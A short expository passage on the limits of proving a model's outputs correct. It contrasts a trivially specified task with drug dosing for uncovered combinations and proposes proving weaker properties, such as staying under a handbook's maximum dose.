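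Proving that an output is correct requires a definition of "correct". The definition is trivial when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody can write one down for the right dose of a drug in a combination that no handbook covers, so a tool cannot prove that the model's recommended dose is correct. It might still prove something weaker, such as that the model never recommends more than the handbook's maximum dose for the drug by itself.
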